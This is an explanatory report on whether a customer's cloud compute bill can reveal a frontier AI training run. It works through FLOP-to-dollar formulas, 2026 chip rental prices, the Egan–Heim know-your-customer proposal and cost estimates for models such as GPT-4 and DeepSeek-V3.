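# Can a large compute bill show that a customer is training a frontier AI model?

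## Why a compute bill might reveal a training run

A compute bill is what one customer pays one provider for the use of AI chips over a stated period. Most cloud customers have small compute bills, but a developer training a large AI model on rented chips can owe tens of millions of dollars, and the provider sees the bill grow for months before the model is released to the public. Since the most capable models may also be the most dangerous, researchers and governments have looked to providers for early notice of large training runs. Whether the bill alone is enough for that depends on which other customers have bills that large, and on how many training runs never appear in full on one bill.

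### What the money buys

Compute is the computing work that chips do, or their capacity to do it. The work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the compute used in training to the distance a car has travelled.

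*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example using Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip that many developers still had in 2024. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations (FLOP) a second, or about 1.9e20 (1.9 × 10^20) a week. OpenAI did not publish the training compute for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, but the common outside estimate is about 2e25 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* implies the same figure, since it puts 1e26 FLOP at roughly five times GPT-4's compute. At full speed, a single A100 would need about two thousand years to perform that many operations, and ten thousand would need ten or eleven weeks. In practice, a training run achieves only a share of the chips' peak speed, called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the same ten thousand chips would need half a year.

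The chips also have to be close together. During training, they process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up. The chips share this work and must keep exchanging results, so slow connections would leave them idle. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of chips as normal for the leading models. Few developers can pay for such a cluster up front, so many rent from a compute provider, usually a large cloud company, which charges by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour).

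Customers use chip-hours for inference as well as training. Inference means running a trained model to answer people's requests. A single answer takes very little compute, but a popular model may have hundreds of millions of users. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, inference over a model's life can use several orders of magnitude more compute than its training did. Because inference can run on the same kinds of chip at the same hourly price, a large bill shows that a customer used many chips but not what it used them for.

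### A proposal borrowed from banking

In October 2023, Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, proposed the best-known plan for using what compute providers know. Their paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, starts from a gap in US export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese firm could still rent the same chips over the internet, and no rule required US cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

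Know-your-customer (KYC) law requires US banks to establish who a customer is and who owns it, monitor the account, and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim wanted compute providers to do something similar for the few customers above a compute threshold, measured in operations rather than dollars. They suggested setting it at the level of the leading models of the day, GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. The provider would verify the company and its owners, ask in general terms what the chips were for, keep records, and watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose. It would also report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government. Egan and Heim thought the burden was bearable because it would fall only on rich firms, and cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train.

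Compute accumulates as the customer uses it, so the provider cannot always tell in advance who will reach the threshold. In an appendix, they argue that in most cases it can. Chips were scarce, so a customer who wanted thousands of them had to ask early. Purchases in the "two-digit dollar millions" also usually went through negotiations with sales staff, who had their own reasons to check that the customer could pay. For customers whose needs grow along the way, the provider would count chip-hours and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold were GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP, the warnings would come at 1e25 and 1.6e25 FLOP. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

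Egan and Heim also expected that setting the threshold somewhat too high or too low would do little harm, because almost no customers would be near it. Most would use a tiny fraction of the threshold amount, and a few would far exceed it, often from their first order.

The expectation comes from reasoning about what AI systems cost, not from data on actual customers. In a June 2023 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim guessed that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. He was describing training runs that cost single-digit millions of dollars, so even fewer customers should have had bills ten times larger. But this was an informed guess, and the market has grown enormously since.

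Inference and development work also tend to fill the gap between the two groups. Egan and Heim left inference out of their proposal, but a company that serves a popular model can use any amount of compute between that of the small users and the largest ones. They also note in a footnote that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the training itself, because developers refine the model repeatedly. A provider could therefore record 2e25 FLOP for a developer whose final run took only 5e24 to 1e25. The division into two groups may still hold for individual training runs, but it is much less reliable for bills.

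### Why they counted operations

A threshold in dollars would have been simpler, because a provider knows what it has charged at least as well as it knows how many operations its chips have performed. Egan and Heim do not explicitly argue against one. They favor a threshold in operations, arguing that compute is a guide to what a model can do and that the provider can calculate the total from the type of chip and the chip-hours on the invoice, without looking at the customer's code or data.

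Dollars are an imperfect measure of compute because the same training run can cost different amounts on different chips. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of a 1e26 FLOP run on two generations of Nvidia chip. On the newer H100, at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, the run takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69.4 million. On the A100, at 80 cents an hour and 60% utilisation, it takes about 150 million chip-hours and costs $119 million, some 70% more. Part of the difference arises because the H100 can calculate faster by using shorter, less precise numbers. Clark then multiplied his results by 1.5 to allow for bugs and hardware failures, which raises the H100 figure to $104 million.

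Compute also gets cheaper over time. Heim and Koessler report that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that pace, a sum fixed in October 2023 would pay for about 2.7 times as much training in October 2026, and increasingly small developers could afford any given number of operations. Not every customer pays the list price, either. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates training costs by multiplying chip-hours by historical rental prices, and warns that the method is less reliable for an individual model if the developer owns its chips or has a special partnership with a cloud company.

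Setting the threshold in operations instead of dollars avoids the price problem but leaves others. Multiplying chip-hours by peak speed gives only the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed, and the provider also needs their utilisation to work out the actual number. A count of operations also mixes training with inference, just as a bill does. Using dollars therefore adds one more source of error to an already rough measure, but the provider's accounts department already has the dollar figure for every customer, and no conversion is needed.

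### A reason to ask, and two ways to be wrong

A spending flag is a rule that marks a customer for closer review once its compute bill passes a set amount. The account manager might then call to ask what the customer is running on the chips and who owns the company. A legal threshold goes further by imposing duties on whoever crosses it. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 1e25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks.

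Heim and Koessler's principle is that the more crudely a measure tracks risk, the lighter and more provisional its consequences should be. They regard even training compute as very crude, since it only roughly tracks a model's abilities, which only roughly track risk. They therefore want compute thresholds to serve as an "initial filter" before closer examination. A compute bill is cruder still, because it is only a rough guide to compute. On their principle, it can justify questions and not much else, which puts a spending flag closer to Egan and Heim's 50% warning than to the threshold itself.

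Even a rule that only prompts questions can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a flagged customer that is not training a model at GPT-4 scale, for example a company that rents thousands of chips to run a popular chatbot. A *false negative* is a training run at GPT-4 scale that the rule misses, perhaps because the developer split the work between two providers and neither bill reached the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of these runs but also flags more customers that are not training such a model.

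If the sum that triggers a flag is published, a developer can stay below it by splitting up its chip orders. Egan and Heim note that when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began to split their payments across days and accounts.

### Three targets, and a test value

Both errors depend on what the flag is supposed to find. The target here is a training run at GPT-4 scale, which uses about 2e25 FLOP. The target is defined by compute alone, so a badly planned run of that size counts even if the resulting model is poor.

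A GPT-4-level model is one about as capable as the original GPT-4, regardless of how much compute it took to train. That distinction hardly mattered in 2023, but developers have since learned to get more out of each operation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, there would be nearly five doublings between GPT-4's release and October 2026, and a model of the same ability would need about 7e23 FLOP. This projection assumes that an average pace from past years held throughout, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, a flag built to find 2e25 FLOP runs could miss such a model even if it also caught runs one-fifth that size.

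The British government's definition of frontier AI, which Heim and colleagues adopt, covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears. Spending has risen with it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, all of it through cloud companies. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* projects that the most expensive publicly announced model will cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. A developer at the frontier will exceed almost any spending threshold within weeks, but exceeding one set at GPT-4's cost no longer shows that a customer is near the frontier.

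A bill of $70 million is a reasonable test value for judging how well spending indicates a training run at GPT-4 scale. OpenAI does not disclose exactly what GPT-4 cost, as Meyer (2024) noted in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* in *Fortune*, but $70 million is within the range of published estimates and somewhat above the $50 million that Egan and Heim cite. Heim and Koessler also give $70 million, but as the cost of the chips for a run of 1e26 FLOP, assuming that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. Clark's $69.4 million is for a run of the same size. Neither work proposes flagging customers at that sum. A run of 1e26 FLOP is five times larger than GPT-4's, so $70 million can pay for one training run at GPT-4 scale or, on newer chips at a good price, five.

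## How much training $70 million buys

Whether $70 million pays for one training run at GPT-4 scale or five depends on what the chips cost, how fast they are, and how much of the bill goes to the run itself. One formula combines these:

training FLOP = (dollars ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × share of the bill spent on the final run

Dividing the bill by the hourly price per chip gives chip-hours, and multiplying by 3,600 converts these to chip-seconds. Multiplying by peak speed and utilisation gives total operations. The last term keeps only the share used in the final run, the long run that produces the finished model.

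The European Commission uses almost the same method to decide which models fall under the strictest duties of the AI Act. *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), offers developers the formula C = N × L × H × U. C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the average utilisation. In one of the annex's examples, a developer trained an image generator for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At a peak speed of 300 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 1e23 FLOP.

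N × L is the number of chip-seconds, which a provider can also get from the bill and the price. The important difference is the last term. A developer knows which chip-hours went into which model, so the Commission can list what to count. Fine-tuning and generating private synthetic training data count, even if the developer later throws some of the data away. Safety evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments don't count. The Commission's total can be larger than the compute used in the final run, but it is smaller than the compute on the bill of a developer that also pays for research.

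Broadly, the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. A provider can't expect to estimate that accurately from a bill, because it knows its own prices and chips but has to guess the utilisation and the share of the bill that went to the final run. A regulator that sets one sum for all providers also has to guess the price and the chip.

### Two worked cases

Suppose first that a customer rents A100s at $1.50 an hour and spends every dollar on one run. The $70 million buys 46.7 million chip-hours, or 1.68e11 chip-seconds. The chips could perform 5.2e25 FLOP at the A100's peak of 312 teraFLOP per second, but at 35% utilisation they perform about 1.8e25, just short of GPT-4 scale. A run of 2e25 FLOP would cost $76 million on these assumptions, so a $70 million flag would be close to the right level.

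The same sum buys 35 million chip-hours on the newer H100 at $2 an hour, or 1.26e11 chip-seconds. The H100's peak is 989 teraFLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation this gives about 5e25 FLOP. A run at GPT-4 scale takes only 14 million of those chip-hours, which cost about $28 million.

The Commission's annex includes a second formula, which puts training compute for many language models at roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the short pieces of text a model trains on). By that formula, 5e25 FLOP would train a model with 400 billion parameters on about 21 trillion tokens. A provider can't normally use this formula, because only the developer knows both numbers.

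Clark's estimate, at the same price and utilisation, was that $69.4 million buys 1e26 FLOP, twice as much. His figure implies a peak speed of about 2,000 teraFLOP per second, which the H100 reaches when it calculates with 8-bit numbers. The 989 figure is for 16-bit numbers, which are more precise but take twice as long to process. (Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit speed of nearly 2,000, but only for calculations in which half of certain numbers are zero, and large training runs rarely meet that condition.)

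The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the number format. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers could therefore reach a FLOP threshold for as little as half the money. The actual saving is usually smaller, because developers keep some calculations in a more precise format and the faster chips sit idle more of the time until data arrives.

### What the final run leaves out

Both cases assume that the whole bill goes to one successful run. Egan and Heim note that total compute use can be two to four times the training compute, in which case the final run gets between a quarter and a half of the bill. The H100 result then drops from 5e25 FLOP to between 1.2e25 and 2.5e25, so $70 million may or may not buy a run at GPT-4 scale. The A100 result drops to between 4.6e24 and 9.2e24, well below that scale.

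A $70 million flag would catch a wasteful developer but miss an efficient one, which may well be more capable, even if their final training runs were the same size. A developer whose total compute use is twice that of its final run can train at GPT-4 scale on H100s for $56 million, which is below the threshold. A developer whose total is four times its final run would pay $112 million.

Egan and Heim offer no data for the range, so it deserves little confidence. A company that follows a published recipe may need few experiments, while Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI suggest that final runs used only a small part of its research compute in 2024. The range also leaves out inference, and counting it could make training's share far smaller.

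Hardware failures also reduce how much training a bill buys, but they are easy to count twice. If a fault stops a run for a day, the customer usually still pays for the chips. A provider can count that day as lower utilisation or as a smaller share of the bill going to training, but not both. Clark's extra factor of 1.5 for bugs and failures would reduce the H100 result from 5e25 to 3.3e25 FLOP before any allowance for experiments.

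### A current chip at late-2026 prices

Nvidia's B300 is a much newer chip, with a peak speed of roughly 2,250 teraFLOP per second in 16-bit numbers. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives a rental price of $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, based on an index from Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for computing capacity. At that price, $70 million buys 9.7 million chip-hours, or 3.5e10 chip-seconds. At 40% utilisation, that yields about 3.2e25 FLOP if all the money goes to one run. A GPT-4-scale run would cost about $44 million. With Egan and Heim's multiplier, the final run gets 7.9e24 to 1.6e25 FLOP, all below GPT-4 scale.

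Seventy million dollars buys less training on B300s than on H100s at $2 an hour, because the newer B300 is about 2.3 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic but costs 3.6 times as much to rent. This comparison is a little unfair to the B300 because H100 prices have risen. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), reported figures from the price-data company Silicon Data that put the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 by August. At $3, $70 million buys 3.3e25 FLOP on H100s, almost the same as on B300s.

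These are market averages, and individual prices vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists H100s at prices from $1.38 an hour on small clouds to $12.29 from the largest providers. Google Cloud's list price worked out at roughly $11.06 per chip an hour. At the lowest price, $70 million would buy about 7.2e25 FLOP, and at the highest, about 8e24.

A customer spending $70 million would rarely pay those list prices, because it would probably commit to months or years of rental in return for a discount. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis keeps separate price indices for each type of chip and for rental terms from on-demand to five years, so an H100 has no single price even on a given day.

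A cluster's size can also push the price up. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports a SemiAnalysis finding that contract prices for B300s and the related GB300s fell by 10% in November 2026. It also reports Elon Musk's reply that prices were falling only for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and for work that does not need fast connections, and were rising significantly for large, well-connected clusters. Musk was describing his own experience of the market and published no data. If he is right, prices rose for the customers a flag is meant to find, even though the average fell.

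The article also shows why a low hourly price may not save money. A company that gets a 10% discount but needs 20% more hours for the same job pays 8% more. In the formula, the extra hours appear as lower utilisation. Because a lower price can come with lower utilisation, combining the lowest market price with the best utilisation would probably overstate what a customer can train.

### How far the result moves

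The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The last column applies Egan and Heim's multiplier.

| Chip and price per hour | Utilisation | Number format | FLOP if the whole bill pays for one run | FLOP if a quarter to a half of it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100, $1.50 | 35% | 16-bit | 1.8e25 | 4.6e24 to 9.2e24 |
| H100, $2.00 | 40% | 16-bit | 5.0e25 | 1.2e25 to 2.5e25 |
| H100, $2.00 | 30% | 16-bit | 3.7e25 | 9.3e24 to 1.9e25 |
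| H100, $2.00 | 50% | 16-bit | 6.2e25 | 1.6e25 to 3.1e25 |
| H100, $3.00 | 40% | 16-bit | 3.3e25 | 8.3e24 to 1.7e25 |
| H100, $11.06 | 40% | 16-bit | 9.0e24 | 2.3e24 to 4.5e24 |
| H100, $2.00 | 40% | 8-bit | 1.0e26 | 2.5e25 to 5.0e25 |
| B300, $7.19 | 40% | 16-bit | 3.2e25 | 7.9e24 to 1.6e25 |
| B300, $7.19 | 40% | 8-bit | 6.3e25 | 1.6e25 to 3.2e25 |

Utilisation affects the result less than number format or price does. Raising utilisation from 30% to 50%, the figure the Commission assumes in its examples, increases the result by two-thirds. Changing the number format can double it, and price differences between providers can change it more than fivefold. The 8-bit rows are upper limits because they assume that the chips maintain 40% utilisation at twice the speed.

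A provider could narrow the range for a particular customer by combining billing information with basic technical data on how the hardware runs. Heim and colleagues expect that these would be enough to estimate how much compute a job has used. This would remove most of the doubt about price and utilisation, but it would be more complicated than looking only at the bill.

### Why the billing period matters

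The formula gives the same total however long the customer takes to spend the money. At $2 per chip-hour, $70 million buys 35 million chip-hours, enough to rent about 4,000 H100s for a year or about 14,600 for 100 days. A company might use 4,000 chips all year for research or to answer users' requests. To the provider, renting 14,600 for 100 days and then giving them up looks much more like a single large training run.

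A customer that steadily uses 4,000 chips can still train at GPT-4 scale. At 40% utilisation, the run would take 146 days, leaving the chips free for other work for the rest of the year. Flagging only sudden peaks would miss this run.

Without any time limit, on the other hand, the flag would eventually catch almost every regular customer. A company that rents 400 H100s at $2 an hour each pays $7 million a year and would reach $70 million after ten years, even though a GPT-4-scale training run would take at least four years on that many chips. A very short period would miss some GPT-4-scale runs. A customer would need about 48,600 H100s to spend $70 million in 30 days at the same price, but a developer that spread a GPT-4-scale run over 100 days would need only about 5,850 and would pay $8.4 million every 30 days.

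Calendar years are a poor choice too. A 100-day run that starts in mid-November puts about half of its cost in each year, so a $70 million run would go unnoticed in both. A rolling period, such as the previous 365 days, avoids this. But a longer period includes more inference and more of the experiments that came before the final run. The run is then a smaller share of the bill, so the provider can't choose the period and the multiplier independently.

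The period also affects how early the warning comes. With 14,600 H100s, a developer reaches 2e25 FLOP after 40 days, when its bill is $28 million. Its bill reaches $70 million only on day 100, by which time it could have completed two and a half training runs of that size. A provider that waited for the total would therefore question the developer two months after it reached 2e25 FLOP. The provider could instead watch the rate of spending, about $700,000 a day from the start in this case, or check the contract, since Egan and Heim note that many customers specify the total when they sign.

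### Keeping the sum up to date

The worked cases show how quickly a fixed spending threshold can become outdated. If a regulator had set the threshold at $70 million based on A100s, developers renting H100s at $2 an hour could have completed a GPT-4-scale run for far less.

Lowering the sum every year to correct for this would have been a mistake in 2026, because chip rental prices rose that year, even though computing has become cheaper over the long run. Carmen Li, who runs Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that rental prices for all chips had fallen in 2025 but had risen since January 2026. On Liquid Compute's index, the B300 cost $4.55 an hour in late November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026. At 40% utilisation, the most training that $70 million could buy on B300s therefore fell from 5.0e25 FLOP to 2.9e25.

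Even old chips became more expensive to rent. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz compared rents with a simple forecast in which a chip loses value evenly over six years. Every chip model the firm tracked cost between 9% and 143% more to rent than the forecast implied.

A fixed spending threshold misses more GPT-4-scale runs when chips get cheaper, and flags more customers whose compute is far below that scale when chips get more expensive. Politics can change prices as well as technology can. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, attributed the 7% fall in the B300's price in November to new US restrictions on Chinese customers, which had left data centers in Asia with spare chips.

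An index would adjust the sum automatically. Turning the formula around gives the amount to set:

flag in dollars = target FLOP × price per chip-hour ÷ (3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × share spent on the final run)

At the B300's price, the spending threshold for flagging a customer would have been $56 million in late November 2025, $95 million at the end of October 2026 and $89 million a month later. These figures assume a target of 2e25 FLOP, 40% utilisation and half the bill going to the final training run.

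The regulator would first have to decide which chip's price to use. The cloud company Nebius raised its rates on 1 October 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* lists the new hourly rates as $4.50 for the H100, $5.40 for the H200, $8.50 for the B200 and $9.50 for the B300. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, and the B200 is about as fast as the B300 in 16-bit numbers. At these rates and 40% utilisation, a GPT-4-scale run would cost $52 million on B200s and $76 million on H200s. If the aim is to miss few runs, it is safest to use the suitable chip with the lowest cost per run. That chip will change over time, and the estimate will also change if developers move to 8-bit numbers.

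A regulator would also need a price series that it could trust. S&P Global Energy has begun publishing daily US prices for renting H100, H200, B200 and B300 chips, both on demand and under cheaper terms that let the provider interrupt the rental. It publishes them under its Platts brand, long used in oil and gas trading. But customers and providers agree the vast majority of deals in private, according to Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Platts currently collects only spot prices, those for immediate rental, from specialised AI clouds, so its series would not show what a customer with a $70 million contract pays.

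Existing indices can also differ widely. Andreessen Horowitz, using figures from the data company Ornn, found that B200 rents had risen by 120% between January and the autumn of 2026. Li put the rise for on-demand chips, including the B200, at 15% to 20%, and Silicon Data's August figures show a similar increase. Li's figures are probably earlier, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a $70 million flag from January would have become $154 million using Ornn's figures and at most $84 million using Li's.

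Some of the problems are technical and have known remedies. SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* rejects implausible jumps and carries a missing price forward for a limited time, so that the index does not move sharply when one source drops out. Whether chip-hours are similar enough to share a price is harder to settle. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that the exchange operators CME and ICE planned to offer futures contracts tied to rental indices but were still waiting for regulatory approval, and that the US futures regulator had asked for public comment. Doubts about whether compute is standardised enough for such trading apply equally to a legal threshold.

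Token prices can't replace chip rents as the basis for adjusting the flag. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that the two moved in opposite directions in 2026, so a flag tied to token prices would have moved the wrong way.

Even a perfect price index would only keep the dollar threshold in line with 2e25 FLOP. Egan and Heim want the government to review the compute threshold itself regularly, because better algorithms may make smaller runs dangerous and better defences may make larger ones acceptable. A national average price also can't account for the gap between a provider that charges $2 an hour for an H100 and one that charges $11. Each provider would have to adjust the dollar threshold to its own prices and chips, and a provider with that information could count operations instead.

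## What known models cost to train

Real training runs provide a check on the formula, but developers almost never publish their compute bills. Most of the available dollar figures are outsiders' estimates, and two figures for the same model can differ twentyfold because they include different costs.

### How outsiders estimate the cost

An estimate of a model's training cost starts with chip-hours. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) took the type of chip, the number of chips and the length of the run from the developer or from credible press reports, as they explain in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* Their full paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, also estimates chip-hours from a model's total FLOP.

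To price those hours, the researchers assumed that the chips lose about 28% of their value a year. They calculated the cost of a training run as the value the chips lost during it, plus electricity. An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020, and its share of the server and network brings the total to roughly $31,000. At that rate, this equipment loses about $1 of value an hour in its first year and half that in its third. The researchers also priced the same hours at historical cloud rents, which gave results about twice as high on average. Rent also covers the building and the provider's staff and profit.

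Neither method covers the work before the final run. For GPT-4 and three other models, the researchers therefore estimated the full cost of development, including experiments, failed attempts and the pay of research staff. They assumed that total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. This is close to Egan and Heim's range of two to four, and some evidence supports it. The Meta team that trained OPT-175B in 2022 estimated that the model's total cost was roughly twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, an open research model of similar size, smaller versions used about 63% of the compute.

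Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* suggests that more recent developers spend more than twice as much on all R&D compute as on final training runs. It uses the stock-market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. In theory, companies that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's spending fits that idea and Z.ai's does not, but Epoch has data on only three companies.

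A compute provider doesn't see staff costs, which made up 29% to 49% of the total for the four models. The rental method of pricing chips should come closer to what a customer pays than the write-off method, and OPT-175B gives some support for this. Its training log recorded 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million, 25% too low, and the write-off method gave $700,000, 65% too low. For BLOOM, the actual cost was probably between the two estimates. Both runs cost about $2 million or less, so they are a weak test of these estimates at GPT-4's scale.

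### GPT-4: from $40 million to $800 million

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, counting only electricity and the value the hardware lost. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey that gets its cost estimates from Epoch AI, uses cloud rental prices instead. The 2024 edition gave $78 million, according to ZDNET's *Gen AI training costs soar yet risks are poorly measured*. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* gives $79 million, adjusted for inflation.

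Adding experiments and failed attempts raises the written-off hardware cost to $90 million. Buying all the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put GPT-4's cost at "more than" $100 million, which Meyer calls vague. Altman did not say what he was counting, and the figure could mean several things. Multiplying the AI Index's rental figure by the median factor of 2.2 gives about $170 million for all the compute used in development. Adding staff to the $90 million of hardware gives $140 million to $190 million, if hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total, as it did across the four models. Altman could also have meant the final run alone, because the researchers' 90% range for write-off estimates is 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4.

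The earlier A100 calculation gave $76 million for a run of this size, close to the AI Index figure. The two figures agree partly because both calculations multiply chip-hours by a plausible rental price. Neither uses the price OpenAI paid Microsoft, its cloud provider.

If the rental figures are roughly right, GPT-4's final training run alone cost close to $70 million, and OpenAI's whole bill for developing the model was well above that. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, seven months before its release, so a flag based on the whole bill could have given useful early notice.

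### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published much more than OpenAI did. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained its V3 model in 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nearly all of that, 2.664 million hours, went to the main training run, which lasted less than two months on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour and calculated a total cost of $5.576 million.

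The Commission's second formula provides a check on the chip-hours. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3e24 FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute. To do that much work in the reported time, the chips had to reach about 35% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is ordinary. DeepSeek did much of the calculation in 8-bit numbers, however, and the chips reached only about 17% of their 8-bit peak, well below the 40% assumed in the earlier 8-bit estimates.

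*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling rules and reached a similar estimate of 2.9e24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, roughly 10% fewer chip-hours than DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate was $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, because it assumed a much lower price per hour. The chip-hour figure is therefore fairly reliable, but the dollar figure depends on the assumed price.

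DeepSeek states that the $5.576 million leaves out earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also transferred reasoning skills to V3 from a separate model in its R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours listed for that stage can hardly include training the other model. Stanford HAI cites reports that the true cost was significantly higher once salaries, research and equipment are included. These omissions matter when comparing companies' budgets, but they do not bring the compute near the $70 million line. At four times the final run, the top of the usual range, DeepSeek would have used about $22 million of compute, and reaching $70 million would take more than twelve times the final run.

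DeepSeek may not have paid a provider even the smaller sum. It describes the cluster as its own, and the $2 rental price is used only to estimate the cost of the work.

### Eight models against the $70 million line

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the training effort that developers have reported for open models, including 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss and about 6 million H200-hours for Apertus, a Swiss public model. The guide gives no dollar cost for either, so the table uses DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour for both. The compute figure for Apertus is calculated from its parameters and training tokens, and the one for gpt-oss assumes 40% utilisation.

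| Model and release | Training compute (FLOP) | Training cost | Basis of the cost | Multiple of $70 million | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1e25 | $79 million | Cloud rents | 1.1 | Stanford HAI; compute from Epoch AI |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 5.0e25 | $192 million | Cloud rents | 2.7 | Stanford HAI; compute from Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 3.8e25 | $170 million | Cloud rents | 2.4 | Stanford HAI; compute from Epoch AI |
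| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3e24 | $5.6 million | Reported hours at $2 | 0.08 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.4e25 | "A few tens of millions" | Developer's remark | Probably below 1 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Probably above 4.6e26, the estimate for Grok-3 | $490 million | Estimated hours at about $2 | 7 | Epoch AI |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | About 3e24 | $4.2 million | Reported hours at $2 | 0.06 | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
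| Apertus-70B, September 2025 | 6.3e24 | $12 million | Reported hours at $2 | 0.17 | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |

The costs are not strictly comparable. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on H100s, and at 40% utilisation the run would have taken about 27 million chip-hours. The AI Index figure of $170 million therefore implies a rental price of more than $6 per chip-hour. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $53 million and fall below the threshold. The gap is even wider for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google trained on chips it designed itself. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that each chip cost Google only about $5,000 and that the run cost $30 million, less than a sixth of the cost at rental prices.

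Even so, any reasonable price for compute would leave DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss below the $70 million threshold and Grok 4 above it. These models show two separate ways a flag at that threshold fails.

A developer can build a GPT-4-level model for far less than GPT-4 cost. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, a later and better model than the original GPT-4. V3's final training run cost about a fourteenth of the AI Index figure for GPT-4. Most of the saving came from needing 6.4 times fewer operations, and the rest from paying about 2.2 times less for each one. V3 is not strictly a false negative, because it used far less than 2e25 FLOP.

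The $70 million test value also fails for the most expensive models. A bill of that size would have been typical of the most advanced training run in 2022, but by 2025 the final run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about seven times as much.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be an exception. It was among the best models available in early 2025, yet Anthropic's comments suggest that it cost no more than GPT-4 to train. Epoch AI derived its compute estimate of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP from those comments, so the estimate is not independent evidence. If the comments are accurate, a frontier developer could still train a leading model for less than $70 million in 2025, and only its other spending would have pushed its bill over the threshold.

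### How many models have reached GPT-4 scale

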